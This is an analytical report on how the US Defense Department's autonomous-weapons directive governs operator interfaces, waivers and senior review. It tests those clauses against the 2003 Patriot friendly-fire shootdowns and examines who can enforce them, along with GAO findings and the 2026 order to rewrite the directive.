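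Two smaller edits also made a waiver easier to request. Under the 2012 text, "the USD(P), USD(AT&L), and CJCS" could request one, which suggests that all three had to agree. The 2023 text lists four officials joined by "or", so any one of them can request it. It also drops the word "operational" from the requirement of urgent military operational need, so a waiver could cover a need that does not come from a current operation.

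Human Rights Watch (2023) counts the waiver among the directive's significant loopholes. A waiver is defensible when waiting would lead to deaths, and an imperfect console may be better than no defense. The Department could have allowed the approvals to be waived while still requiring a short check of the interface, as it once did with the legal review. Congress has since required notice to lawmakers within 30 days of a waiver, including the reasons, a description of the weapon and the expected duration, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

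### The public record of reviews

In March 2019, more than six years after the first directive, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet "been required to undergo the Senior Review". The Congressional Research Service also reported that year that it knew of no weapon having gone through the process.

The statement has several possible explanations. Breaking Defense suggested that either no program had the features that trigger the review or the Department had waived the review for those that did. Programs might also have remained experimental, or their offices might have judged the weapons exempt. Kahn adds that some Department leaders treated the review as a bureaucratic barrier to autonomous weapons, so services may have avoided proposing weapons that would need it.

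After the 2023 reissue, the Department stopped giving such answers. That January, Mary Wareham of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots said the Pentagon had told the group it could not comment on specific weapons. Horowitz gave DefenseScoop a similar answer in the summer. In August an unnamed senior defense expert told the outlet, "We have started that process", but added that the details were classified. In September a spokesperson declined to comment on particular weapons. Bajak (2023) reported in *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* that in November another spokesperson would not say whether the Department was assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon.

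The August remark is the best public evidence that the Department has used the new process, but it does not establish that any weapon completed a review. The phrase "that process" could also mean that the working group had begun advising programs.

Later official publications add little. In February 2024 the Congressional Research Service (2024) wrote in a primer that the United States was "not known to currently have" lethal autonomous weapons in its inventory. By March 2026 it had replaced this with a statement that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the country was developing or had developed such weapons. The newer wording is more cautious but discloses no weapon, and the primer does not give the number of reviews, approvals or waivers.

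A law passed in December 2024 requires the Department to give Congress yearly lists of weapons that received approval or a waiver, with dates, so Congress should have some figures. According to DefenseScoop (2024), the lists must also include weapons under review and those that did not receive approval. The reports must be unclassified but can have a classified annex, and the Department does not have to publish them. No figures from them appear to be public.

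An outsider therefore cannot tell whether the three officials have ever examined a console or refused one. Even a complete list of approvals and refusals would leave out exempt weapons such as the anti-drone gun. To learn how a service judged that gun's interface, an outsider would need the exemption record, the test report and the recordings of what operators did.

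## Checking the clauses against the Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Outsiders rarely see records of how a real console performed, but two accidents with the Army's Patriot system left a good deal of public evidence. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The directive did not exist yet, but applying its 2023 text to these cases gives some idea of which faults it would have required someone to fix.

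A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a van from which a small crew controls them. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorizes it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. This description comes from *Patriot Wars* (2017) by John Hawley, an Army psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s and helped lead a study of the accidents for the Army Research Laboratory.

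### The two shootdowns

The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait early on March 23, local time. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when its display showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, heading straight for them. The battery sent a friend-or-foe query and received no reply. The crew fired in self-defense and hit the Tornado at about 18,000 feet. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that the crew had followed the rules of engagement and that American investigators found no negligence.

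After this accident, some units kept their launchers in standby, which prevented Patriot from firing, even in automatic mode, until someone returned them to "ready". On April 2, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. In Hawley's account, the tactical director at battalion headquarters told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile and found the F/A-18 instead.

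The official account differs somewhat from Hawley's. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported US Central Command's finding that two batteries and a command center all mistook the jet for a missile. Their matching reports made them more confident, and the center ordered two missiles launched. However, NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quoted Central Command's summary, which stated that the center had ordered the battery "to launch status". This is closer to Hawley's version. The difference matters because a deliberate order to fire would not involve confusion about modes.

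The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, warned that there was often too little data to establish exactly what had failed. Its full report is classified.

### What the directive would have required

The table separates what the 2023 text clearly requires from what a reviewer could have argued for.

| Cause | Clear requirement | Arguable requirement |
|---|---|---|
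| Misclassification | Testing and design that reduce a known fault to an acceptable level | Classification software that relevant personnel can explain |
| Failed friend-or-foe identification | The same duty for Patriot's own equipment; nothing for the Tornado's | A display that shows when identification codes are missing |
| Display | For the F/A-18, an indication of the mode, if the director's display lacked one | The evidence behind a "missile" symbol |
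| Automatic mode | None | A setting that requires consent to each engagement |
| Little time to decide | None | A display of how long the crew can safely wait |
| Training | Instruction in the limits of the system's autonomy | More practice with false alarms |
| Isolation from the network | None | Limits on using a battery without its normal communications |

### Misclassification and friend-or-foe signals

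Patriot's computer identified missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a friend-or-foe reply. The criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered many models from around the world, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The British board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

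The interface clauses would not have required different criteria, because they concern how a system presents its conclusions, not whether those conclusions are correct. The directive's testing requirements are more relevant. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) reports that a series of operational tests had revealed the misclassification problem, but software upgrades had not fully corrected it. Officials who knew those results could hardly have had "sufficient confidence" that Patriot would function as anticipated. The directive would still have let them choose the remedy, such as tightening the criteria or requiring operators to approve each shot.

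Testing could reveal the fault but could not have shown that Patriot was safe enough for this war. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so the two shootdowns amount to about one per 20,500 sorties. To show with 95 percent confidence that the true rate was below that, testers would have needed roughly 61,000 independent flights past a battery without a mistake.

The Tornado did not answer the friend-or-foe query because its transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The directive does not cover a British aircraft's transponder. The American battery's equipment for encrypted queries (Mode 4) was working, but the battery had no codes loaded for the simpler unencrypted type (Mode 1) that all coalition aircraft used.

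Missing codes are arguably part of "system status", so a reviewer could have asked for a display that distinguished an aircraft that had failed to reply from one that the battery could not query properly. The directive does not clearly require such a display, and there is no public information on whether the console already had one. The display might not have saved the Tornado, because a transponder without power could not have answered either type of query.

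Patriot's identification problems predated the 2003 shootdowns. The Defense Science Board wrote that Mode 4 had performed poorly in many training exercises and that it remained "puzzled" about the lack of a robust fix. In Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Philip Coyle, a former head of operational testing at the Pentagon, said joint tests as far back as the early 1990s had found communications problems when air-defense systems tried to tell friend from foe. As with the classification software, the directive's general duty to minimize failures would have applied to this equipment, but the interface clauses would not have required a better radio signal.

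### The display and the order to the launchers

The symbol on the Patriot crew's screen wrongly showed the Tornado as an incoming missile. The crew easily understood the symbol and responded as trained, shooting the aircraft down. On a literal reading, the display was therefore readily understandable despite the error.

A reviewer could have cited the clauses' stated purpose, informed decisions, to ask that the console show why the computer had chosen that symbol. The crew might then have compared the object's speed and altitude with those of a real missile. The Defense Science Board said the displays, software and operating procedures were poorly matched to conditions in Iraq, but its public summary does not describe a particular fault.

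Robert Riggs, a reporter embedded with a Patriot battery, said operators wondered whether a target was real or "a figment of a computer's imagination", according to an article from The Register in the AI Incident Database. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) explains that false missile tracks could appear when Patriot radars operated close together and followed the same aircraft. If trained operators cannot tell which tracks are real, the display is arguably not readily understandable. A clearer symbol would not have removed the interference, but a warning about it might have made the crews more cautious.

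The interface clauses apply most strongly to the F/A-18 case. If Hawley is right, the tactical director made a mode error by bringing the launchers to ready, which was a sensible precaution in semi-automatic mode but released them to fire in automatic mode. Hawley thinks the director did not know or did not remember which mode the system was in. If the director's display did not show the mode, it failed the requirement for transparent feedback on system status. This assumes that the director counts as an operator, which seems reasonable for someone whose orders could release a missile.

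The case is weaker if the display did show the mode, because a reviewer would then have to argue that the indication was too easy to overlook. The reviewer might cite the directive's example of an interface that distinguishes the operator's actions from the system's. A message such as "launchers will fire when ready" would have made that distinction, but the directive does not require that particular solution.

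The order also raises a problem under the clause on switching, because a command that prepares a launcher in one mode and lets it fire in another is hardly a clear procedure for activating a function. But units had improvised the use of standby after losing confidence in the automatic mode, so the designers may never have expected it. The directive also requires combatant commanders to use weapons consistently with their design, testing and operator training. The improvised procedure arguably broke that rule, which would make the commanders partly responsible for a confusion that the design made possible.

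### The automatic mode and the time available

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system built to shoot down nuclear missiles. Hawley describes the mode as mostly all-or-none, with few points at which operators could influence an engagement. That suited Safeguard, but Patriot worked in crowded airspace. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use the automatic mode. It changed its approach after the 1991 Gulf War, in which Patriot had needed that mode to engage Iraqi ballistic missiles.

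The human judgment clause would not clearly have ruled out automatic mode. The US government cites Patriot as a weapon for which less human involvement can be better, and a commander who selects automatic mode is exercising judgment. A reviewer could have replied that the appropriate level of human judgment was higher in Iraq, where the Defense Science Board put the ratio of friendly aircraft flights to enemy missiles at about 4,000 to one. The reviewer might then have asked for a setting in which the computer prepared an engagement and an operator approved it, but the Army could have answered that Patriot already had a semi-automatic mode.

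An earlier general rule had not settled such arguments. Hawley says air-defense systems had to operate under "positive human control", a term nobody had clearly defined. In his experience, the rule had little effect on development or operations, and officials would say a system complied even if this meant little more than having someone at the console.

The accounts also differ on how long the Patriot crew had to decide whether to fire at the Tornado. The Ministry of Defence gives about one minute, while Hawley gives less than 10 seconds, though the two figures may cover different intervals. The crew could have checked the object's speed and perhaps contacted the neighboring battery in a minute, but could have done little more than react to the symbol in 10 seconds.

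The directive does not set a minimum decision time, and the speed of an incoming missile limits how long a crew can wait. But the British board found that Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was changing. A display showing the latest moment the crew could safely fire might therefore have been useful. A reviewer could have justified it on the grounds that operators need to make informed decisions, though the status clause does not expressly require information about individual engagements.

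### Training and isolation

Training is the directive's requirement that applies most clearly to the Tornado case. Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The British board considered this crew fully trained, but found that the course had focused on generic threats instead of threats specific to Iraq or ways to identify false alarms. Hawley adds that operator training had not covered the known misclassification problem.

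Under the directive, the military services must periodically review training to ensure that operators understand the limits of a system's autonomy in realistic conditions. A course that taught operators to trust the system and left out a known fault would not meet this requirement. However, correcting the course would not necessarily have changed the console. The console's faults could even be hard to find by testing it with graduates of such a course, who might find a display easy to use because they accepted whatever it showed.

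The battery was also unusually isolated because its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. The crew reached battalion headquarters by radio through a nearby battery. The Ministry of Defence calls this "autonomous" operation, which here means working apart from the battalion, not running in automatic mode. The board thought a wider picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognize the Tornado as friendly.

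Complying with the interface clauses would not have given the battery the communications equipment it lacked. A screen that correctly showed "no data link" would have met the status clause, and the crew presumably already knew about the problem. A reviewer could have argued that using a battery without its normal communications was inconsistent with its design and testing, but the directive does not specifically prohibit such use.

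The British board also criticized the rules of engagement and the routes assigned to returning aircraft. The directive requires people to follow the rules of engagement, as this crew did, but it does not require the rules to be strict enough to protect friendly aircraft, and it does not cover aircraft routes.

### Whether Patriot would have needed senior review

Patriot would probably have been exempt from senior review in its missile-defense role, because incoming missiles are materiel, their attacks are time-critical, and an operator can stop an engagement or abort an interceptor in flight. The exemption's limit to "materiel" targets would have been little obstacle in 2003, when Patriot was assigned to defend itself against anti-radiation missiles but had no assigned role against aircraft. A Patriot intended to shoot at crewed aircraft would raise Kallenborn's question of whether equipment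 with people inside counts as materiel.

The exemption covers the defense of staffed installations and platforms with people on board, so a Patriot protecting an air base clearly qualifies. The case is less clear for the battery that hit the Tornado, which mainly protected ground troops. The Arms Control Association also reports that some Patriots moved into Iraq with American forces. A later DOT&E report describes the system's mission as defending "deployed forces and critical assets".

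A camp may count as an installation, and vehicles carrying soldiers are platforms with people on board, but soldiers on foot in open country are neither. On a strict reading, the directive would require senior review of a Patriot intended to defend only such soldiers when in automatic mode. In practice, the Army could probably have relied on Patriot's role in defending bases and vehicles, so top officials would not have had to examine its console.

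### The case against judging by hindsight

Once people know that a missile hit a friendly jet, almost any general duty can look decisive. A critic who might have approved the console a month before the shootdown can now say that the display was not understandable enough, the feedback not transparent enough or the level of judgment not appropriate. Hawley makes a similar objection to an Army board that recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not stopping the interceptor after launch, calling its reasoning an obvious example of hindsight bias. Central Command later announced that no disciplinary action was warranted.

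In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning about automation in air defense, and a technical specialist on the Army's investigation later told him that it had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot". Together with the test results, this is good evidence that the faults were discoverable, but weaker evidence that the directive would have made anyone correct them. Ding quotes Hawley's recollection of an early Patriot interface so sensitive that "an insect could land on it even and change the settings". User tests had exposed the problem, but the Army had already spent the money and fielded the interface.

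Human-factors specialists had also assessed Patriot for about 20 years without emphasizing its most serious problem, the operators' declining ability to supervise an increasingly automated system. Hawley reviewed their reports and found that the early ones concentrated on controls, symbols and other matters covered by Military Standard 1472, and relied heavily on questionnaires. Later assessments were much the same and did not discuss the decline. An evaluator applying the interface clauses could have made the same mistake by approving each part of the screen without asking whether the crew could control the weapon.

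Patriot also engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, with eight successes and one probable success. A design that required more checks might have saved the two jets, but it might also have let a missile through.

The Patriot alone cannot show how well the clauses would work in general. Ding finds similar interface problems aboard the USS Vincennes, an Aegis ship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. The airliner was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending. The display did not show the rate of change in altitude, so operators had to calculate it by comparing readings during combat. The clause on understanding fits that defect better than it fits the Tornado symbol. Still, studying known accidents cannot show how many weapons with equally poor displays never had an accident.

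### What changed afterwards

After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its approval, even in self-defense. The Army later increased oversight of engagement decisions, revised the software and added incidents like those of 2003 to training. British officials recommended changing the Tornado's friend-or-foe system so that the cockpit warning would respond to every kind of failure.

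The most relevant interface change was a control called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly to an engagement, as Hawley explains in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). It replaced the practice of holding launchers in standby and gave crews the second look they had wanted.

The accident reports, not the directive, prompted these changes. By early 2005, Hawley's team and the Defense Science Board had both recommended more operator control, and Hawley described Weapon Safe 21 months before the directive's first version came out. There appears to be no public evidence connecting later Patriot changes to the directive.

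The Army developed a software package called Post-Deployment Build 6 partly to correct the faults of 2003. Hawley reports that during its operational test, mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent". The request to release the software to units nevertheless described the system as sound and mostly left out the problems with operator performance and training.

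## Who can enforce the requirements, and with what penalty

The Army mostly left the problems with operators out of its request to release Patriot's corrected software. To stop such a request, someone outside the program has to know about the problems and have the power to refuse it.

Enforceable design regulation has a standard that binds the builder, an inspector independent of the builder, a penalty for designs that fall short, and findings that others can see. For comparison, the Federal Aviation Administration requires airliner cockpit controls and information to be "clear and unambiguous", which is hardly more exact than the directive's wording. But airlines cannot fly a new model until the agency certifies it, and the agency can fine the manufacturer and publish orders to correct an unsafe design. The agency leaves much of the checking to the manufacturers' own employees, so the checking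 is not fully independent, but the manufacturer does not issue the certificate.

### Whom the directive binds

A Department official who ignores the directive disobeys an order from the Deputy Secretary. But the duty to design understandable interfaces falls on officials such as the Secretary of the Army, who will probably never use those interfaces themselves.

This follows from the way the Department writes directives. The Department of Defense's *Standards for DoD Directives (DoDDs)* (2012), dated a month after the first version of 3000.09, allowed directives to assign duties only to senior officials. Writers had to state what an official must do and leave out the procedures for doing it. They were also supposed to define performance standards that each part of the Department could use to "evaluate their success". The interface clauses contain no such standards, and even if they did, a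 service would be evaluating itself rather than being inspected independently.

The directive's interface requirements reach an engineer only if every level passes them down, through service regulations, requirements documents and the contract. At each step, an office can replace "readily understandable" with a numerical standard, copy the phrase unchanged or leave it out.

Standard clauses in federal supply contracts let the government reject equipment that does not meet the specification and make the contractor correct it. If the contract for the anti-drone gun requires the console to show a mode change within half a second and it takes two seconds, the Army can refuse delivery. If the contract does not mention the mode display, the Army will probably have to order a change and pay for it. A contractor who knowingly submits false test results to get paid risks triple damages under the False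 Claims Act, but supplying a bad console is not in itself a violation of that law.

Program offices may also have trouble learning from each other's contracts. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has examined how agencies buy AI. Defense Department officials told it they were not prepared to share knowledge from these purchases because their policies did not require them to collect lessons learned, which can include contract terms on testing.

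### Rulemaking, lawsuits and military law

The Department did not have to consult the public about the directive. The Administrative Procedure Act, the main statute on how federal agencies make rules, exempts military functions, agency management and contracts from its requirement for public notice and comment.

These exemptions cover only procedure, so the Department can still issue regulations that bind people outside the government where a statute gives it the power. It could also write a standard interface clause for all weapons contracts. If the clause would impose significant costs on contractors, a separate procurement statute would generally require the Department to publish it for comment, a more public process than the one that produced the directive.

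An outsider who sued the Department for breaching the directive would almost certainly lose. A plaintiff in federal court must show a concrete injury that the court can remedy, and a campaign group that objects to a display has none. Courts sometimes make agencies follow their own rules under the *Accardi* doctrine, from a 1954 immigration case, but mainly when those rules protect individuals. The directive instructs officials and does not give pilots or civilians any rights. In *Gilligan v. Morgan* (1973), the Supreme Court also refused to let judges supervise the training and equipping of the National Guard, because it considered this a matter for military professionals and the elected branches.

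People hurt by a weapon have a concrete injury but face other obstacles. Under *Feres v. United States* (1950), service members cannot sue the government for injuries incident to their service. The Federal Tort Claims Act, which allows many other injury claims against the government, excludes claims arising from combatant activities in wartime. Relatives of people killed when the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner sued the United States and companies involved in building the ship's Aegis combat system. A federal appeals court rejected the claims against both the government and the companies in *Koohi v. United States* (1992).

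Contractors have some protection outside combat too. *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) concerned a Marine helicopter pilot who drowned after a crash. His father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outward, against the pressure of the water. The Supreme Court held that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of any danger it knew about that the government did not.

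A specification that only repeated the directive's phrase "readily understandable" would hardly be precise enough for the government contractor defense. Detailed screen designs approved by the government could be, so an approval meant to catch a bad console may also protect its manufacturer in court.

Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice makes it an offense to violate a lawful general order or regulation, or to be derelict in one's duties. Under the *Manual for Courts-Martial*, however, regulations that only supply general guidelines for military functions may not be enforceable as general orders. A colonel who approves a confusing screen could argue that the interface clauses are guidelines of this kind, and that they assign the duty to the service secretary. A dereliction charge would be more plausible if the colonel had a specific duty to test the screen and failed to do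 so.

The directive's ban on using a weapon outside the exempt categories without specific approval is easier to apply. A commander who knowingly turned the anti-drone gun on people at the fence would break a definite prohibition. The military code does not cover most of the civilians who design, buy and approve consoles, though the Department can discipline those it employs.

### Who inspects the console

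Several bodies can examine a weapon's interface, and they differ in how far they stand from the people who want the weapon.

| Body | Answers to | What it can do about a poor console |
|---|---|---|
| Developmental testers | Usually the program office or its service | Report faults while the design can still change |
| The service's operational test agency | The service's leadership, not the program office | Report whether ordinary crews can use the weapon |
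| Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) | The Secretary of Defense, with reports to Congress | Reject a test plan and report a failure on weapons the office oversees |
| Inspector general | The Secretary of Defense and Congress | Audit and recommend |
| GAO | Congress | Audit and recommend |

None of these offices can forbid the Department to field a weapon. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) comes closest. By statute, a major weapons program cannot go beyond low-rate production until operational testing is complete and the director has reported to the Secretary of Defense and Congress on whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. Suitability includes human factors, so a confusing console can count against the weapon. But the law requires only that the director report, so the Department can go ahead even if the report is unfavorable.

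The directive also limits most of the director's work to weapons "under DOT&E oversight", meaning major programs and others that the Department designates. A cheap anti-drone gun might not qualify. The service would still have to test it under the director's general standards, but the director's staff might never evaluate the results.

The office now has fewer people for this work. In a memo of May 27, 2025, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior executive, and to end contractor support. News reports put the previous staff at 94, about twice as many. Hegseth justified the cut by writing that a review had found redundant and nonessential work. The director's statutory duties did not change. A staff of 46 can still read what the services send, but it includes fewer specialists who can attend a test and notice that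 every raid was too easy or that nobody recorded the gun's true mode.

Developmental testing has a different weakness, which is that the official who supervises it is also responsible for advancing the technology being tested. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering evaluates this testing for the whole Department, sets research priorities for autonomy, and signs the first approval in the senior review. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 14, 2026), the Department also placed its chief AI officer under this Under Secretary in August 2025. That officer monitors the AI in these weapons and previously reported directly to the Deputy Secretary.

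The directive applies to the inspector general's office, as it does to every other part of the Department, but doesn't require the office to check interfaces. The office can still choose to do so. In 2022 it audited the Integrated Visual Augmentation System, Army goggles that show soldiers maps and other information. The auditors found that the program had not defined a minimum level of user acceptance, and warned that buying the goggles without one could waste up to $21.88 billion. The inspector general can therefore criticize a program for lacking a minimum standard even when no rule sets one. But the president can remove an inspector general, and President Trump dismissed the Department's in January 2025, along with more than a dozen others.

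GAO is the only body in the table outside the executive branch, but it depends on the Department for information. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of DoD Processes and Procedures for Addressing Information Requests* (2025) recommended that the Department and GAO agree on procedures for requests involving highly sensitive information, which is likely to include records of a senior review.

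The Department is also slow to respond. In a letter on its priority recommendations, GAO complained that the Department had submitted about half of its comments and reviews of draft reports late. The Department had carried out 19 of 89 open priority recommendations since June 2023. These recommendations covered its work in general, and some may take years, but the figures give an idea of how quickly it might act on a criticism of a console.

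### What happens if a console falls short

The clearest penalty in the directive is that senior reviewers can refuse to approve a system. The directive contains no fines, no scale of disciplinary measures and no rule that automatically stops a program.

Another provision, paragraph 2.9.d, applies to every weapon under the directive, including exempt ones. It requires the services to "consider for support" only weapons consistent with the directive's standards. A service secretary could cite this to withhold money from a gun with a confusing console. But the secretary would be judging the service's own product, and the directive does not require a separate finding that the console complies before the gun is funded.

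Congress can also withhold money, as it did with the Army's goggles. After many soldiers reported headaches, eyestrain or nausea in tests, lawmakers rejected a request for $400 million to buy up to 6,900 of the goggles in fiscal year 2023 and provided $40 million to develop a better version. A poor interface can therefore cost a program its production money. However, the goggles were not a weapon under the directive, and nausea is easier for legislators to understand than a mode error.

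Career consequences are harder to trace. An officer has to explain a delay to improve a weapon's console right away, but may be in another job before anyone discovers a fault in a console he or she accepted. After the F/A-18 shootdown, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, who was operating the system. There is no public sign that anyone recommended punishing the people who approved the design.

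No public record shows the Department stopping or redesigning a weapon because its interface violated the directive. Such a decision may be recorded in classified files, or a program may have quietly corrected its console before review. Known redesigns, such as the one involving Patriot's Weapon Safe control, had other causes.

In another example, the Navy destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore in 2017, killing ten sailors, after its crew became confused about which touch-screen station controlled the steering and engines. The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency that investigates accidents, found that the design of the touch-screen controls had made operator errors more likely. In 2019 the Navy said it would put physical throttles back on its destroyers. The Board cannot order the Navy to change a ship, but its public finding, together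 with sailors' complaints and the ten deaths, was apparently enough to prompt the change.

### What outsiders can see

Little of the evidence about consoles is public. DOT&E publishes an annual report on the programs it oversees, but sensitive findings may appear only in restricted versions. Anyone can request a test report or an exemption record under the Freedom of Information Act, but the Department can withhold classified information and internal deliberations.

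GAO's October 2026 report is the most recent outside review of how military AI projects follow the Department's rules. It examines Responsible AI, the Department's approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. A 2021 memo from the Deputy Secretary set out six basic tenets for this approach, and a 2022 plan called the Pathway divided the work into 64 lines of effort.

GAO surveyed ten parts of the Department about one AI project each. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists them: the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command and three defense agencies. The projects included automatic target recognition. The survey ran from June 12 to August 14, 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*, and GAO updated its project summaries through March 2026.

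| Subject | Answers from the ten projects |
|---|---|
| Requirements that match the Responsible AI tenets | Four had none |
| Continuous monitoring of the system's outputs after deployment | Seven expected it; three did not know |
| Risks in operational use | Six had identified some; four had not |
| Oversight bodies set out in guidance | Nine had established them or begun to |
| Oversight activities set out in guidance | Seven had taken steps |

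The ten projects are a small part of the 378 that the Department had counted by February 2026, and GAO cautioned that the results cannot show how common the problems are. The answers also came from officials describing their own work. Some are hard to interpret, because the six who had identified risks may have looked for them more carefully than the four who had not. The survey ended before the Department's January 2026 strategy, which made speed a priority, so it cannot show how that strategy affected compliance.

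The report's findings about the Department as a whole are firmer. The council that coordinates Responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 and still had no charter. The division in charge had filled three of its ten authorized positions by February 2026, and 29 of the 64 lines of effort were incomplete in April. GAO recommended that the Department charter the council and act on staffing, and the Department agreed to both. Eisner reported that it had done neither by October 22.

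GAO examined Responsible AI guidance. It did not set out to test consoles or check compliance with Directive 3000.09, and none of its main findings concerns either, so its report cannot show whether weapons meet the interface clauses.

Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told Eisner that the tenets come from a memo, which is "not a department instruction". For weapons, however, the 2023 directive makes some of this guidance mandatory by requiring their AI to be consistent with the Department's ethical principles and the Pathway. If one of the four projects without matching requirements is a weapon, its program may have broken the directive. The published numbers are not enough to determine this, because a program can be consistent with a principle without writing it into its requirements.

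Bot Mutiny notes that the Air Force told GAO that industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. This is particularly relevant to the 2023 clause on technologies that relevant personnel can audit and explain. If such a model were part of a weapon, the Air Force would need contract terms that gave its evaluators access, because the directive alone would not oblige the company to provide it.

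### Whether internal rules can bind anyway

Rules can constrain an organization even if no court can enforce them. In "Internal Administrative Law" (2017), the legal scholars Gillian Metzger and Kevin Stack argue that agencies' internal directives, guidance and structures are a form of law and an important way to control what officials do. Military programs are well suited to this sort of control because their managers need approvals and money at every stage, and an official who withholds either can stop the work faster than a judge could.

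There is some evidence that the directive has influenced the services without anyone imposing a penalty. According to Kahn, services may have avoided proposing weapons that would need senior review, and officers such as Pelini believed that policy forbade weapons it allowed. In both cases, though, the rules affected which weapons the services pursued or thought they could pursue, and neither case involved a better operator's screen.

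The GAO findings suggest the opposite, but they are only a partial test. The Responsible AI tenets had a detailed plan and support from senior officials, yet four of ten projects had no matching requirements. Compliance with the interface clauses may be better because a signed directive carries more authority than a memo. But nobody outside the service has to confirm that an exempt weapon meets those clauses, just as nobody had to confirm that the ten projects met the tenets.

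The effect of an approval requirement also depends on how strictly the approving official applies it. Hegseth said in January 2026 that the risks of moving too slowly on military AI outweigh the effects of "imperfect alignment". Program managers who hear this from the Secretary will expect more trouble for delivering a weapon late than for giving it a mediocre display. The same chain of command could make interfaces a priority just as quickly, for example by refusing production money to any program that had not tested for mode errors.

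Internal control is therefore likely to work best when a particular official must check the interface before signing. The directive requires this only for weapons that need senior review. An official in the service can approve production of the anti-drone gun after reading a summary that leaves out the operators' errors, much as the Patriot request did.

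## Who can rewrite the requirements or put them into law

The Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Defense could remove the interface clauses from the directive by signing a revision. Congress can make such a change harder to hide by requiring notice of it. Congress can also write the requirements into a statute, which the Department would have to follow until Congress amended it.

President Trump ordered a new version of the directive on June 5, 2026, and on June 10 a Senate committee finished a bill that would put parts of the current policy into law.

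### The rewrite that the president ordered

Before 2026, the Department had revised the directive's substance only once. According to Breaking Defense, Horowitz told reporters in 2023 that the Department must reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years. The first version lasted slightly longer than that. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 gave the Secretary 90 days to issue an update and ordered a review every year.

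Under the White House memorandum, the yearly reviews are to "account for the rapidly evolving capabilities of AI systems", and the update to the directive is to ensure "the deliberate adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command". The new text must also be consistent with the memorandum's general policy on AI, which calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and requires AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". These two aims could affect interfaces in opposite ways, and the memorandum does not rank them. An official rewriting the directive could treat a long test with 181 operators as a barrier to deployment or as a good way of checking that they can control the weapon.

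The memorandum mentions neither interfaces nor human judgment over the use of force, so the drafters have no explicit instruction to keep or drop the directive's clauses on them. The closest it comes is defining controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and to correct it when necessary. Monitoring roughly matches the directive's clause on system status, and correction matches the clause on switching functions off. But the definition has no counterpart to "readily understandable to trained operators", so an engineer reading logs at a headquarters could monitor a weapon in this sense while its crew was confused.

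Two other tasks in the memorandum could affect consoles. Within 120 days, officials were to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security and to develop a training curriculum that covers the limitations of AI. An annex on sensitive issues will remain classified, and the test methods may too, so outsiders may never see all of the new policy.

### Senator Gallego's letter

A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona wrote to Secretary Hegseth about the risks of a rapid rewrite. He warned that weaker safeguards could lead to attacks on friendly troops and civilians (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). An ally might respond to such an accident by restricting American bases or flights on its territory. Gallego argued that an enemy could therefore try to cause such an accident by manipulating a weapon the Department had fielded in a hurry.

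The senator asked six questions and wanted answers by June 26. The first was how the updated directive would prevent friendly fire, including incidents caused by the recommendations of AI targeting software. The others concerned harm to civilians, manipulation by adversaries and what allies had been told. None was directly about consoles, but after the Patriot accidents a serious answer to the first question would almost have to discuss them. It is unclear whether Hegseth replied. A letter from one senator does not oblige him to, but a congressional committee can issue a subpoena or withhold money.

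### No new text by December

The 90 days ended on September 3. As of December 5, 2026, the Department had not published a new version, so no new interface or human judgment clauses are available to compare with those of 2023. The Department may have finished a text without releasing it, since the memorandum does not require publication. The memorandum also sets no penalty for missing the deadline and creates no right enforceable in court.

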